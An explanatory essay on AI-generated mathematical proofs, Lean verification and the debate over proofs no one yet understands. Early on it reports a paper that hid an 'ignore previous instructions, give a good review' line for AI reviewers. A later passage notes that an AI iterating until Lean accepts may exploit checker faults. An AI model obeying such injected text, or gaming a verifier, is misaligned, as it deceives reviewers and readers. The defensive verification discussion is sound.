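Much less is known about how often correct proofs are rejected. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's October release and getting the reply that at least one of the best-known results was "a serious hallucination". The article doesn't name the result, so readers can't tell whether the proof had a real error or was wrongly rejected.

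An author can also try to manipulate an AI checker. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and give the paper a good review. The instruction was in one of the figures, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The publisher has since retracted the paper.

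## What does a computer-checked proof establish?

An instruction hidden in a paper has no effect on a proof assistant, because the program checks each step against fixed rules and doesn't interpret prose. Mathematicians began to rely on such programs when referees could no longer settle a question. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* gives the example of Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson, who in 1998 announced a proof that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* was only "99 per cent sure" that the proof was correct. In 2003 Hales announced a project to check it by computer, which he finished in 2014.

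Lean users certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day. The value of that certificate depends on what Lean checks and what people still have to check themselves.

### A very small theorem

Leonardo de Moura (2025), who created Lean, introduces the language by defining odd numbers. The following file starts from such a definition and proves that if n is odd, then so is n + 2.

```lean
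def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_add_two (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n + 2) :=
  fun ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨k + 1, by omega⟩
```

Lean deals with it as follows:

1. The first line is a definition. `Nat` is Lean's name for the whole numbers from 0 upward, and `Prop` marks `IsOdd n` as a statement. It holds if there is some k with n = 2k + 1.
2. The line that begins with `theorem` gives the theorem a name and states it. For every n, if n is odd, then n + 2 is odd.
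3. The proof comes after the second `:=`. In Lean, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that a suitable k exists is a pair, made up of a number and a proof that the number works. The function here receives k and a proof `hk` that n = 2k + 1. It returns k + 1 and a proof that n + 2 = 2(k + 1) + 1.
4. The words `by omega` run a tactic, a program that searches for a missing piece of proof. This one does simple arithmetic with whole numbers.
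5. A large part of Lean called the elaborator translates all of this into a proof term, an expression in a minimal language with every step written out.
6. The kernel checks that the proof term proves the statement.

If the author had written k instead of k + 1, the tactic would have had to prove that n + 2 = 2k + 1. That contradicts n = 2k + 1, so Lean would have reported an error.

Bugs in a tactic or the elaborator can't normally let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. This also suits AI, because nobody needs to know whether a person, a tactic or a language model found the proof.

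In Lean, someone who hasn't found a proof yet can write `sorry` in its place, and the file still compiles, with a warning. This works because `sorry` uses an axiom named `sorryAx`, which Lean accepts as a proof of any statement.

The command `#print axioms odd_add_two` lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, including those used by the earlier theorems it relies on. Three axioms are standard. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. `Quot.sound` is used to sort objects into classes, and puts any two related objects in the same class. For a finished proof, the command should list no axioms other than these three.

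### How a file can compile and prove nothing useful

When the kernel accepts a theorem, it has checked that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and everything the file imports, but not that these are what a reader expects.

The simplest mistake is to state a theorem without proving it. In Lean, anyone can define "2 + 2 = 5" as a statement and name it, and the file will compile. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns against this mistake and recommends making sure the build includes the file with the main theorem, since Lean may otherwise never have checked it.

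An added axiom is more deceptive. The line `axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis` adds the whole conjecture as an assumption, so a one-word proof of it passes Lean's kernel. Readers can detect this by checking the proof's list of axioms, which will include `shortcut`.

The list of axioms doesn't expose an altered definition. Suppose someone changes the first line of the example so that n is odd if there is some k with n = k. Every number is then odd, the theorem is still easy to prove, and the list shows no problem. A file can also redefine the whole numbers or addition, so that a line that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem means something else. Authors can also write the wrong statement by accident, as with the rounded-down fractions in the Erdős–Straus conjecture.

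Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation, and every tactic is such a program. A malicious program could add a theorem to Lean's records without having the kernel check it, or take control of the computer.

Lean can speed up a calculation by running compiled code instead of having the kernel work through it. The result is then only as reliable as Lean's compiler and any faster replacement functions that programmers have supplied. Lean lists an extra axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, for these proofs, and external checkers can't check them.

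*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, describes four levels of checking, each adding to the protection of the one before.

| Check | What it adds | What one must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Finds unfinished steps and `sorry` in the theorem itself | All imported files |
| List of axioms | Finds `sorry` and added axioms in earlier theorems too | That the authors of imported files are honest |
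| lean4checker, which sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Finds theorems that bypassed the kernel | That nobody has tampered with the stored files or the meaning of the statement |
| comparator | Finds altered statements and contains malicious code | The five assumptions below |

The check marks are enough for an honest author's everyday work. The manual recommends more protection against malicious proofs, and it groups AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed with them. An AI that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it could stumble on a fault in the checking instead of a proof, without any intent to cheat.

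According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a user of comparator supplies a "challenge" file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a "solution" file from the author. The user also lists the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports the result as plain data containing no programs. Outside the sandbox, it uses the kernel to check the exported proof and confirms that the theorem matches the one in the challenge file.

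If comparator accepts the proof, one still has to assume the following:

- Lean's logic can't prove a false statement from its axioms.
- The kernel carries out that logic correctly.
- Comparator itself works.
- The sandbox holds.
- The statement in the challenge file means what people think it means.

Running several kernels written by different people reduces the risk of a kernel fault. Only people can check the meaning of the statement.

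### Faults found in 2025 and 2026

These assumptions have sometimes failed. In May 2025, after DeepSeek's AI prover had found a bug, Jason Rute (2025) asked in *What are all the checks in Mathlib* how well Mathlib's routine checks would catch similar problems. He wanted to know whether they confirmed that the kernel had accepted each proof, that the proof used no `sorry` or extra axioms, and that the theorem had entered Lean's records with the expected statement. He was concerned that a theorem could go missing unnoticed if no later theorem used it.

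In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two faults in the kernel within a week. Each let a malicious program obtain a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone with a proof of it can prove any statement and its opposite.

Patrick Hulin found one of the faults with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could exploit it only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to cheat, and the fault didn't affect comparator.

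The other fault was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. According to the developers' account, quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick behind it to a small proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

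The kernel had skipped part of its check on certain data types whose definitions are nested inside others. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that a malicious proof could use this fault even against comparator. Nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, did not have this fault but had a different one at the time, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

Kumar's demonstration weakens the usual argument for checking a proof with several kernels, which is that, as Hindustan Times puts it, a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Using several kernels protects well against accidents but less well against someone who looks for a separate bug in each. A stronger guarantee therefore needs a checker that has been proved correct.

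In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. The flaw made the editor show blue check marks beside a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which could have misled anyone who judged the proof by a screenshot.

### The four criteria

On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard set out four criteria for any proof that someone describes as "checked in Lean". His post appeared on the blog of the Xena Project, which he started to translate real mathematics into Lean. The criteria are:

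1. The formal statement is the right one.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid, so it doesn't exploit a fault in Lean.

Alpöge released his proof eight days later. The Lean and Mathlib communities used the four criteria to assess it, and IT之家 (2026) reprints their joint statement in full. Andrew Sutherland kept a public log of his own checks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

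Alpöge proved a statement he did not write, which was already in Mathlib under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. The statement is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is a negative even integer or 1. Excluding s = 1 is harmless because it is the one point where mathematicians leave ζ undefined. Mathlib assigns ζ a value there because a Lean function needs a value everywhere.

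The statement has its intended meaning only if Mathlib defines ζ correctly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes that definition. It appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in July 2025, more than a year before Alpöge's proof. Their project also includes a proof of Dirichlet's theorem that an arithmetic progression contains infinitely many primes if its first term and common difference have no common factor greater than 1. A serious mistake in the underlying definitions would probably have made that proof fail.

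Head Topics reports that Sutherland also tested the statement by checking whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. One of these, the inequality about sums of divisors, does not mention ζ, so a Lean proof of it would convince someone who didn't trust Mathlib's definition of ζ.

**Compilation.** The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and Alpöge distributed it as 14 compressed archives. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported file. The file averages about 3,500 bytes per line of source code, which indicates how much detail the elaborator fills in for the kernel.

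**The match between proof and statement.** In a Lean community forum discussion of claimed proofs of open problems, one user recommended challenge files that import only Mathlib, because they give everybody a clear target. The community wrote such a file for the Riemann hypothesis. Two separate tools, comparator and the comparison mode of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the one in the file.

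This step rules out the altered definitions described above. If Alpöge's library had changed the meaning of ζ or of the complex numbers, its theorem would not have matched a statement built from Mathlib alone.

The checkers tested the proof's validity on the exported data, where no hidden program could interfere. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds (using 80 threads, according to Xataka), and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

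Another checker, lean4lean, went through the library file by file. All 175,187 files passed, although five first hit a step limit and had to be rerun with a higher one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents the program as the first complete Lean 4 checker other than the official one. It is written in Lean, and Carneiro has proved parts of the kernel correct.

Con-leche and a similar program, con-ron, provide the strongest protection against a kernel fault. Each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that the axioms of set theory are sound. Mathematicians already base most of their work on set theory, so this condition adds little to what they assume. The proof also addresses the possibility that the fault is in Lean's logic rather than in a particular program. ENTER.CO says nanoda has the same guarantee, but the joint statement attributes it only to con-leche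 and con-ron.

The state of Sutherland's log on 22 November was as follows:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compilation of all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted |
| Axioms used by the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Nanoda and con-leche, whole export | Accepted |
| Lean4lean, file by file | Accepted |
| Comparison of the five main theorems with their statements | Matched |
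| Official kernel, whole export | Still running |
| End-to-end check | Still running |

The account of the unfinished checks comes from *Гипотеза Римана*, a news report on the log. It doesn't quite agree with the joint statement, which had listed the official kernel among the programs that had already checked the export. It is also unclear whether Sutherland's two remaining runs have finished, but they matter little because the official kernel had accepted every file separately and other programs had accepted the whole export.

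The joint statement certifies only the classical Riemann hypothesis, while Sutherland's five theorems include the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The evidence for these wider theorems is good, but fewer people have publicly vouched for their exact statements.

### What has happened since

People have to do most of the remaining work. Alpöge still has to put the proof into a readable form, and Rubinstein's draft guide is a start. Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that Sutherland agreed there was "much work to be done".

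The count of 17 million lines of Lean is a more reliable measure of the proof's length than the figure of 250,000 pages, because anyone can repeat the count. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) reports that Alpöge later apologised for a joke about the page figure.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has been slower to react than the Lean community. HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" on the day of its release but warned that real understanding would be long and difficult to reach. Two days later the institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved". By early December it had moved the problem to a list of "Active problems", which HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*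 takes as a sign that a strict review is beginning.

The institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, and Bridson points out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They normally require publication in a peer-reviewed journal of international standing, and a Lean library isn't a journal article. The institute's board can accept another form of publication if its scientific advisers recommend it. At least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. Even if a suitable paper came out in January 2027, the institute could not award the prize before January 2029.

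This delay isn't evidence against the proof. The rules require mathematicians to have published, read and accepted a solution, and a kernel's check doesn't show that they have.

IBTimes Australia also reports that a separate claimed proof of the hypothesis, by a human, appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Masullo wrote the manuscript, and the mathematician Ravi Vakil made it public. The checks on Alpöge's library don't cover Masullo's argument, which needs its own referees or Lean proof. If correct, it would still be valuable as a second proof of the theorem, perhaps one that people can follow.

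### Truth, novelty and importance

The evidence that Alpöge's theorem is true is about as strong as mathematicians can get. Sutherland put the chance that something is amiss at "approximately zero", whereas Hales's referees still had 1 per cent of doubt after four years. Alpöge's theorem could be wrong only if several independent checkers, including two that come with proofs of their own correctness, shared a fault or had matching ones, or if many specialists had misread a one-line statement.

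The same checks can't show that a theorem is new. In September 2026 Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long and contains about 29,500 smaller theorems. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that in November the company Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages that mathematicians have been writing since 2005, into about 16 million lines.

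Both libraries are nearly as long as Alpöge's, and they consist of mathematics that people already knew.

The kernel also doesn't check whether a result is important, because it receives only statements and proof terms. It would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the same rules it applies to the trivial lemma `odd_add_two`.

A Lean proof used to be indirect evidence that a theorem was important, because few people would spend years translating a theorem they didn't care about. Hales's project took more than eleven years. Anthropic had expected the translation of Fermat's Last Theorem to take several years too, but Claude finished it in 11 days with little human guidance. As translation takes less time and effort, a Lean proof becomes weaker evidence that anyone thought the theorem mattered.

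## Is a correct proof that few people understand an advance?

Mathematicians accept that Alpöge's theorem is true, but they disagree about how much they have gained from it. According to International Business Times, James Maynard was "super excited" about the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from an AI. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers told reporters that reading a proof normally gives a mathematician a deep understanding of why the theorem is true. HeadTopics quotes him as saying he doesn't have that understanding yet. He expects the proof to satisfy him because the computer is "way pickier than I am", but he still has to work through it.

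### Understanding as the goal

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, gave the best-known account of this view in his 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics". Its central claim is that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026).

Thurston's main example was his own early career. In the 1970s he quickly proved striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because he was finishing it. Thurston thought many interesting questions remained. He concluded that his papers had given people theorems when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more time explaining his methods, and many others learned to use them. His experience shows that the problem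 is older than AI, since he had proved the foliation theorems himself and they were correct. But this is one person's account of two fields, so it doesn't prove that unexplained theorems generally drive people away.

The essay also discusses the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the theorem. People wanted to know why four colours are enough for any map, and they couldn't learn that from the calculation.

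Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, applies a similar view to AI. Henry Cohn is a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he wrote the essay as a guest on Tao's blog. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the extra work that hastily written code causes later. His argument runs as follows:

1. Answers can be useful, but academic mathematics exists to produce understanding, which lets people apply what they know and extend it.
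2. Usefulness depends on understanding. People who lack it can't tell which question they need answered, so the answer to the question they do ask may not help them.
3. Nobody gains deep understanding passively. Readers have to question an argument and reconstruct it, which takes a whole community a great deal of work even when the author explains it well.
4. If that work never happens, the discovery remains "just words on a page". An impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all".
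5. Current AI models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions. Their proofs may be correct and contain new ideas, but they are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation.
6. Going through such a proof is slow and unpleasant, and mathematicians get less credit for improving a discovery than for making it.

Cohn doesn't mind when someone else solves a problem first. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving the problem of the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, which he had worked on for years. He sees her solution as a gain for himself because it opened up new work. Within about a week, he, Viazovska and three colleagues used her method to solve the problem in 24 dimensions.

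In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao published a letter that he and 24 other Fields medallists had signed. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually teach. The medallists worry that AI companies are pursuing solutions as a benchmark and leaving out the rest of this process.

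In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao had given a similar reason for valuing the Riemann hypothesis, saying mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. By October he was more critical. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that he told a Caltech audience that blindly optimizing for problem-solving alone was now "actively harmful" to mathematics.

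Alpöge's proof may well contain the kind of new ideas Tao hoped for. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes "an astounding amount of mathematics" in the argument. For a weighted sum over primes and their powers up to X, the proof uses a chain of about √X theta lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. If he's right, the solution is still a sign of new ideas, but people have yet to learn them.

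### What people can do with an unread proof

One argument for valuing answers is that they can be useful. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of 21 September, justifies the company's work on the grounds that new mathematics may lead to a wide range of applications. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that mathematicians shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He wants public mathematical knowledge to grow, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries. He admits he fears for his job too, but he thinks recent statements often confuse that fear with the purpose of research. He also wants understanding to grow and people to keep the ability to explore mathematics, so his position partly overlaps with Cohn's.

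Primality testing shows how knowing that a conjecture is true can be useful even without understanding its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test that performs a quick calculation on an odd number n using smaller numbers called bases. A prime passes with every base, but a composite number may also pass with some. For example, 2047 = 23 × 89 passes with base 2 but fails with base 3. Eric Bach later proved that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every odd composite n fails with some base below 2(log n)².

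For n near 10^100, this limit is about 106,000. If n passes the test with every base up to the limit, it is prime. Alpöge's library includes the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which Bach's theorem needs, so a programmer can now rely on the limit without reading the proof. The practical gain is small because other methods can prove that a number is prime without the hypothesis. But many other theorems assume the hypothesis, and they all become unconditional too.

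This is a counterexample to the second step of Cohn's argument, at least in its strongest form. Bach knew exactly which question he needed answered, and he needed only a yes. Cohn could reply that this answer is useful because people had already spent decades working out what follows from the hypothesis. An unread proof is therefore most useful when it fills a gap in a theory that people otherwise understand. The Riemann hypothesis is probably the best example. An AI solution to an obscure question may have no such theory around it.

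An unread proof is less useful for proving further theorems. Alpöge expects his method to extend to an even wider family of functions, but someone, possibly an AI, has to understand the argument to extend it. If AI systems can build on one another's proofs and explain them on request, it matters less that few people have read them.

Tao has suggested preparing for this with automatically generated libraries of rough proofs that people would then refine, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. He wants the libraries to complement human work because people learn things while finding a proof that they don't get from the result alone. Cohn's point about choosing questions would still apply, since people would have to decide what they wanted the machines to find out.

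### Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

Cohn's example of a solution that few can follow is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about sums a + b = c, where a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually r is much larger than c. For 5 + 9 = 14, r is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. For 5 + 27 = 32, however, r is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. According to the conjecture, for any exponent above 1, c is greater than r raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases. If the exponent is 1.01, the sum 5 + 27 = 32 is one of those cases, because 30^1.01 is about 31.

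Mochizuki posted his proof in 2012 in four papers totalling more than 500 pages, using a theory he had developed largely by himself. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing it with him in Kyoto. They concluded that the proof of a crucial inequality, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, has a gap they didn't think he could close. The theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that keeping track of how the copies correspond makes the inequality too weak to prove the conjecture. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating different copies as the same.

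A journal run by Mochizuki's institute published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Publication didn't end the dispute. In September 2026 Cohn still called the work a "purported proof" and wrote that mathematicians had not been able to fully understand it.

Cohn hasn't studied the papers, but he assumes for the sake of argument that they are correct and argues that even a valid proof has little impact if others can't follow it. The example doesn't establish this, because not knowing whether Mochizuki's theorem is true gives mathematicians another reason not to use it. The papers came without a computer-checked proof, so each side could only try to persuade the other. With such a proof, mathematicians could use the abc conjecture as they now use the Riemann hypothesis, even if the papers were still as hard to read.

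### Who accepts a proof

No single body decides whether mathematicians accept a theorem. Journals have the most formal process, but Mochizuki's papers show that acceptance by a journal isn't always enough. Mathematicians can also accept a proof that was never submitted to a journal, as they did with Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. He posted it online in three terse papers in 2002 and 2003. Over the next few years, three teams wrote out the details in accounts of several hundred pages each, and specialists became convinced that the proof was right.

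The Clay Mathematics Institute offered Perelman its prize in 2010, but he turned it down. The institute's rules normally require publication in a journal, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof like Mochizuki's would fail the last condition. News reports sometimes shorten the list of conditions. Head Topics' *Levent Alpoge claims Claude AI helped prove Riemann Hypothesis, pending verification*, for example, mentions peer review and two years of scrutiny but not general acceptance.

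Perelman's case suggests that other people could write the readable account of Alpöge's proof. It doesn't settle whether the institute would accept a proof that mathematicians trust but don't understand. Mathematicians came to trust Perelman's proof by understanding it, so the institute had no reason to make trust and understanding separate conditions in its rules.

Journals may have more trouble with AI proofs than the institute does. Tao thinks many of these proofs are unsuitable for traditional journals because they lack the expected explanation of how one arrives at the argument. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as good as a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month.

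### The Leiden Declaration and the medallists' letter

The most detailed rules for individual authors are in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of 2 June 2026. It grew out of a workshop at Leiden University the previous September, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration asks authors to do the following:

- Include a section in each paper that discloses the software and computing resources they used, including language models and proof assistants.
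- Take full responsibility for correctness and citations, whatever tools they used.
- Search actively for the sources of the ideas in a proof, and tell readers where they could not attribute an idea properly.
- Provide formal proofs where this is feasible and appropriate.
- Give credit only to people and not to automated systems.

It is sometimes hard to follow all of these at once. The Alpöge and Furman version of the August paper on the critical line credits Claude with finding the proof. This honestly discloses how they got the result, but it also credits an automated system, which the declaration rejects.

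The declaration asks mathematical organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication. Blog posts and press releases can support a result but can't replace review. The declaration also suggests that organisations might require a human description of the central argument when an automated tool has found a proof. This requirement would address much of Cohn's concern. Scholze, quoted in Universiteit Leiden (2026), praised the declaration and described human understanding as the goal of mathematical research.

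In their September letter, the Fields medallists criticise companies for rushing to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or cite earlier work, but they don't set rules or list what companies should disclose. They wrote the letter within about a week because they thought the situation was urgent, whereas the Leiden group had spent eight months consulting on a draft.

### The advisory group's recommendations

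OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, the mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers, Hairer, Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that the members are unpaid and, apart from ordinary confidentiality, have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that OpenAI formed the panel, which makes it sound less independent than its members say it is.

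The group consulted mathematicians, received more than 600 replies, and published its advice on 29 September in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it should follow the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands the result yet, the company that produced it has extra duties. Alpöge's proof would fall into the second category, since he says he hasn't mastered all of its mathematics.

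OpenAI's October release came a week later, and the company said it had drawn on the group's advice. It followed some of the recommendations:

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Published results from an unreleased model |
| Publish results as soon as possible | Released the manuscripts 15 days after announcing more than 100 solutions |
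| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, which keeps earlier versions, while considering alternatives |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
| Publish at least a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for 10 of the 372 groups of results |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
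| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Provided Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Reported posing about 4,000 problems |
| Fund efforts to understand the results, with independent bodies distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops and conferences |

The missing details make the results harder to judge. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget, advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model. The average computing time is also a poor guide to the best-known results, because the work on the zero-free half-plane and on the Hodge conjecture did not follow the standard procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated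 Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

The group's advice on how to release the results was not a judgement that the results were correct. International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them, although Engadget describes them as confirmed by the group.

The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that another organisation, the US-based Association for Human Mathematics (about 750 members), denied that the release advanced the subject at all. The association accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's opening request, to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI did go against that request, but that isn't evidence of how valuable the theorems are. Members of the association pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so they would probably have objected to the release however good the mathematics was.

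Paying people to understand the proofs may matter more than any of the disclosures. The advisory group wants the amount to depend on how important and complex the results are, and existing non-profit institutions to decide who receives the money. In late November, Tao was still unimpressed by how the companies were handling their proofs. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that they sit on a pile of this waste and "do some minimal cleanup". But he still calls AI "a wonderful tool" and wants mathematicians to use it in large teams of people and machines.

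## What can a reviewer without specialist knowledge check?

Anyone can compare a theorem's wording with the conjecture, do the arithmetic in a short example and ask how many problems a system attempted. With free software, they can also repeat long calculations, rerun a Lean check or search the literature. Only a specialist can judge whether a long written argument holds, whether its main idea is new and what other mathematicians could do with it. How much the specialist must check depends mostly on the form of the result.

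### A counterexample anyone can check

The easiest results to check come with a certificate, an object that anyone can check by a finite computation. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97.

A certificate of this kind disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. In three dimensions, such a map has nine partial derivatives, one for each pair of old and new coordinates. Their determinant, called the Jacobian, measures how much the map stretches small volumes near a point. If it isn't zero there, the map sends different nearby points to different places. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed as a question in 1939, says that a polynomial map whose Jacobian is the same nonzero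 number everywhere can always be undone by another polynomial map.

Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5. It was short enough to fit into a social media post (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). If we write u for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

F₁ = u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

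F₂ = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Start by checking that two points have the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4), u is 1 and the image is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), u and 3u + 1 are both −1/2, so

F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

F also sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). F has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to three different points.

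The Jacobian takes longer, but only needs ordinary algebra. Replacing xy by u − 1 wherever it occurs gives these derivatives:

| | With respect to x | With respect to y | With respect to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 3u²yz + y³(6u + 1) | 3u²xz + y(12u² − 3u − 1) | u³ |
| F₂ | (9u² − 6u)z + 6y²(3u − 1) | 6ux²z + 27u² − 30u + 4 | 3xu² |
| F₃ | 8 − 6u − 3x²z | −3x² | −x³ |

Multiply each entry in the last column by the determinant of the four entries that remain when you delete its row and column. Then change the sign of the middle product and add up the three. Sorted by powers of z, they are:

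| | From u³ | From 3xu² | From −x³ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² (times x⁴u⁴) | 18 | −27 | 9 | 0 |
| z (times x²u²) | 90u³ − 120u² + 12u | −135u³ + 180u² − 18u − 9 | 45u³ − 60u² + 6u + 9 | 0 |
| No z | 108u⁶ − 270u⁵ + 174u⁴ − 14u³ | −162u⁶ + 405u⁵ − 261u⁴ + 3u³ + 15u² | 54u⁶ − 135u⁵ + 87u⁴ + 11u³ − 15u² − 2 | −2 |

Everything cancels except −2. The Jacobian is therefore −2 at every point, and the conjecture is false.

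A reader who doesn't want to do the algebra can use the few lines of Mathematica in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*, or evaluate the determinant at random points. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so if it weren't constant, the chance of getting exactly −2 with x, y and z chosen at random from the whole numbers up to a million would be at most 18 in a million. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and proved that adding extra coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

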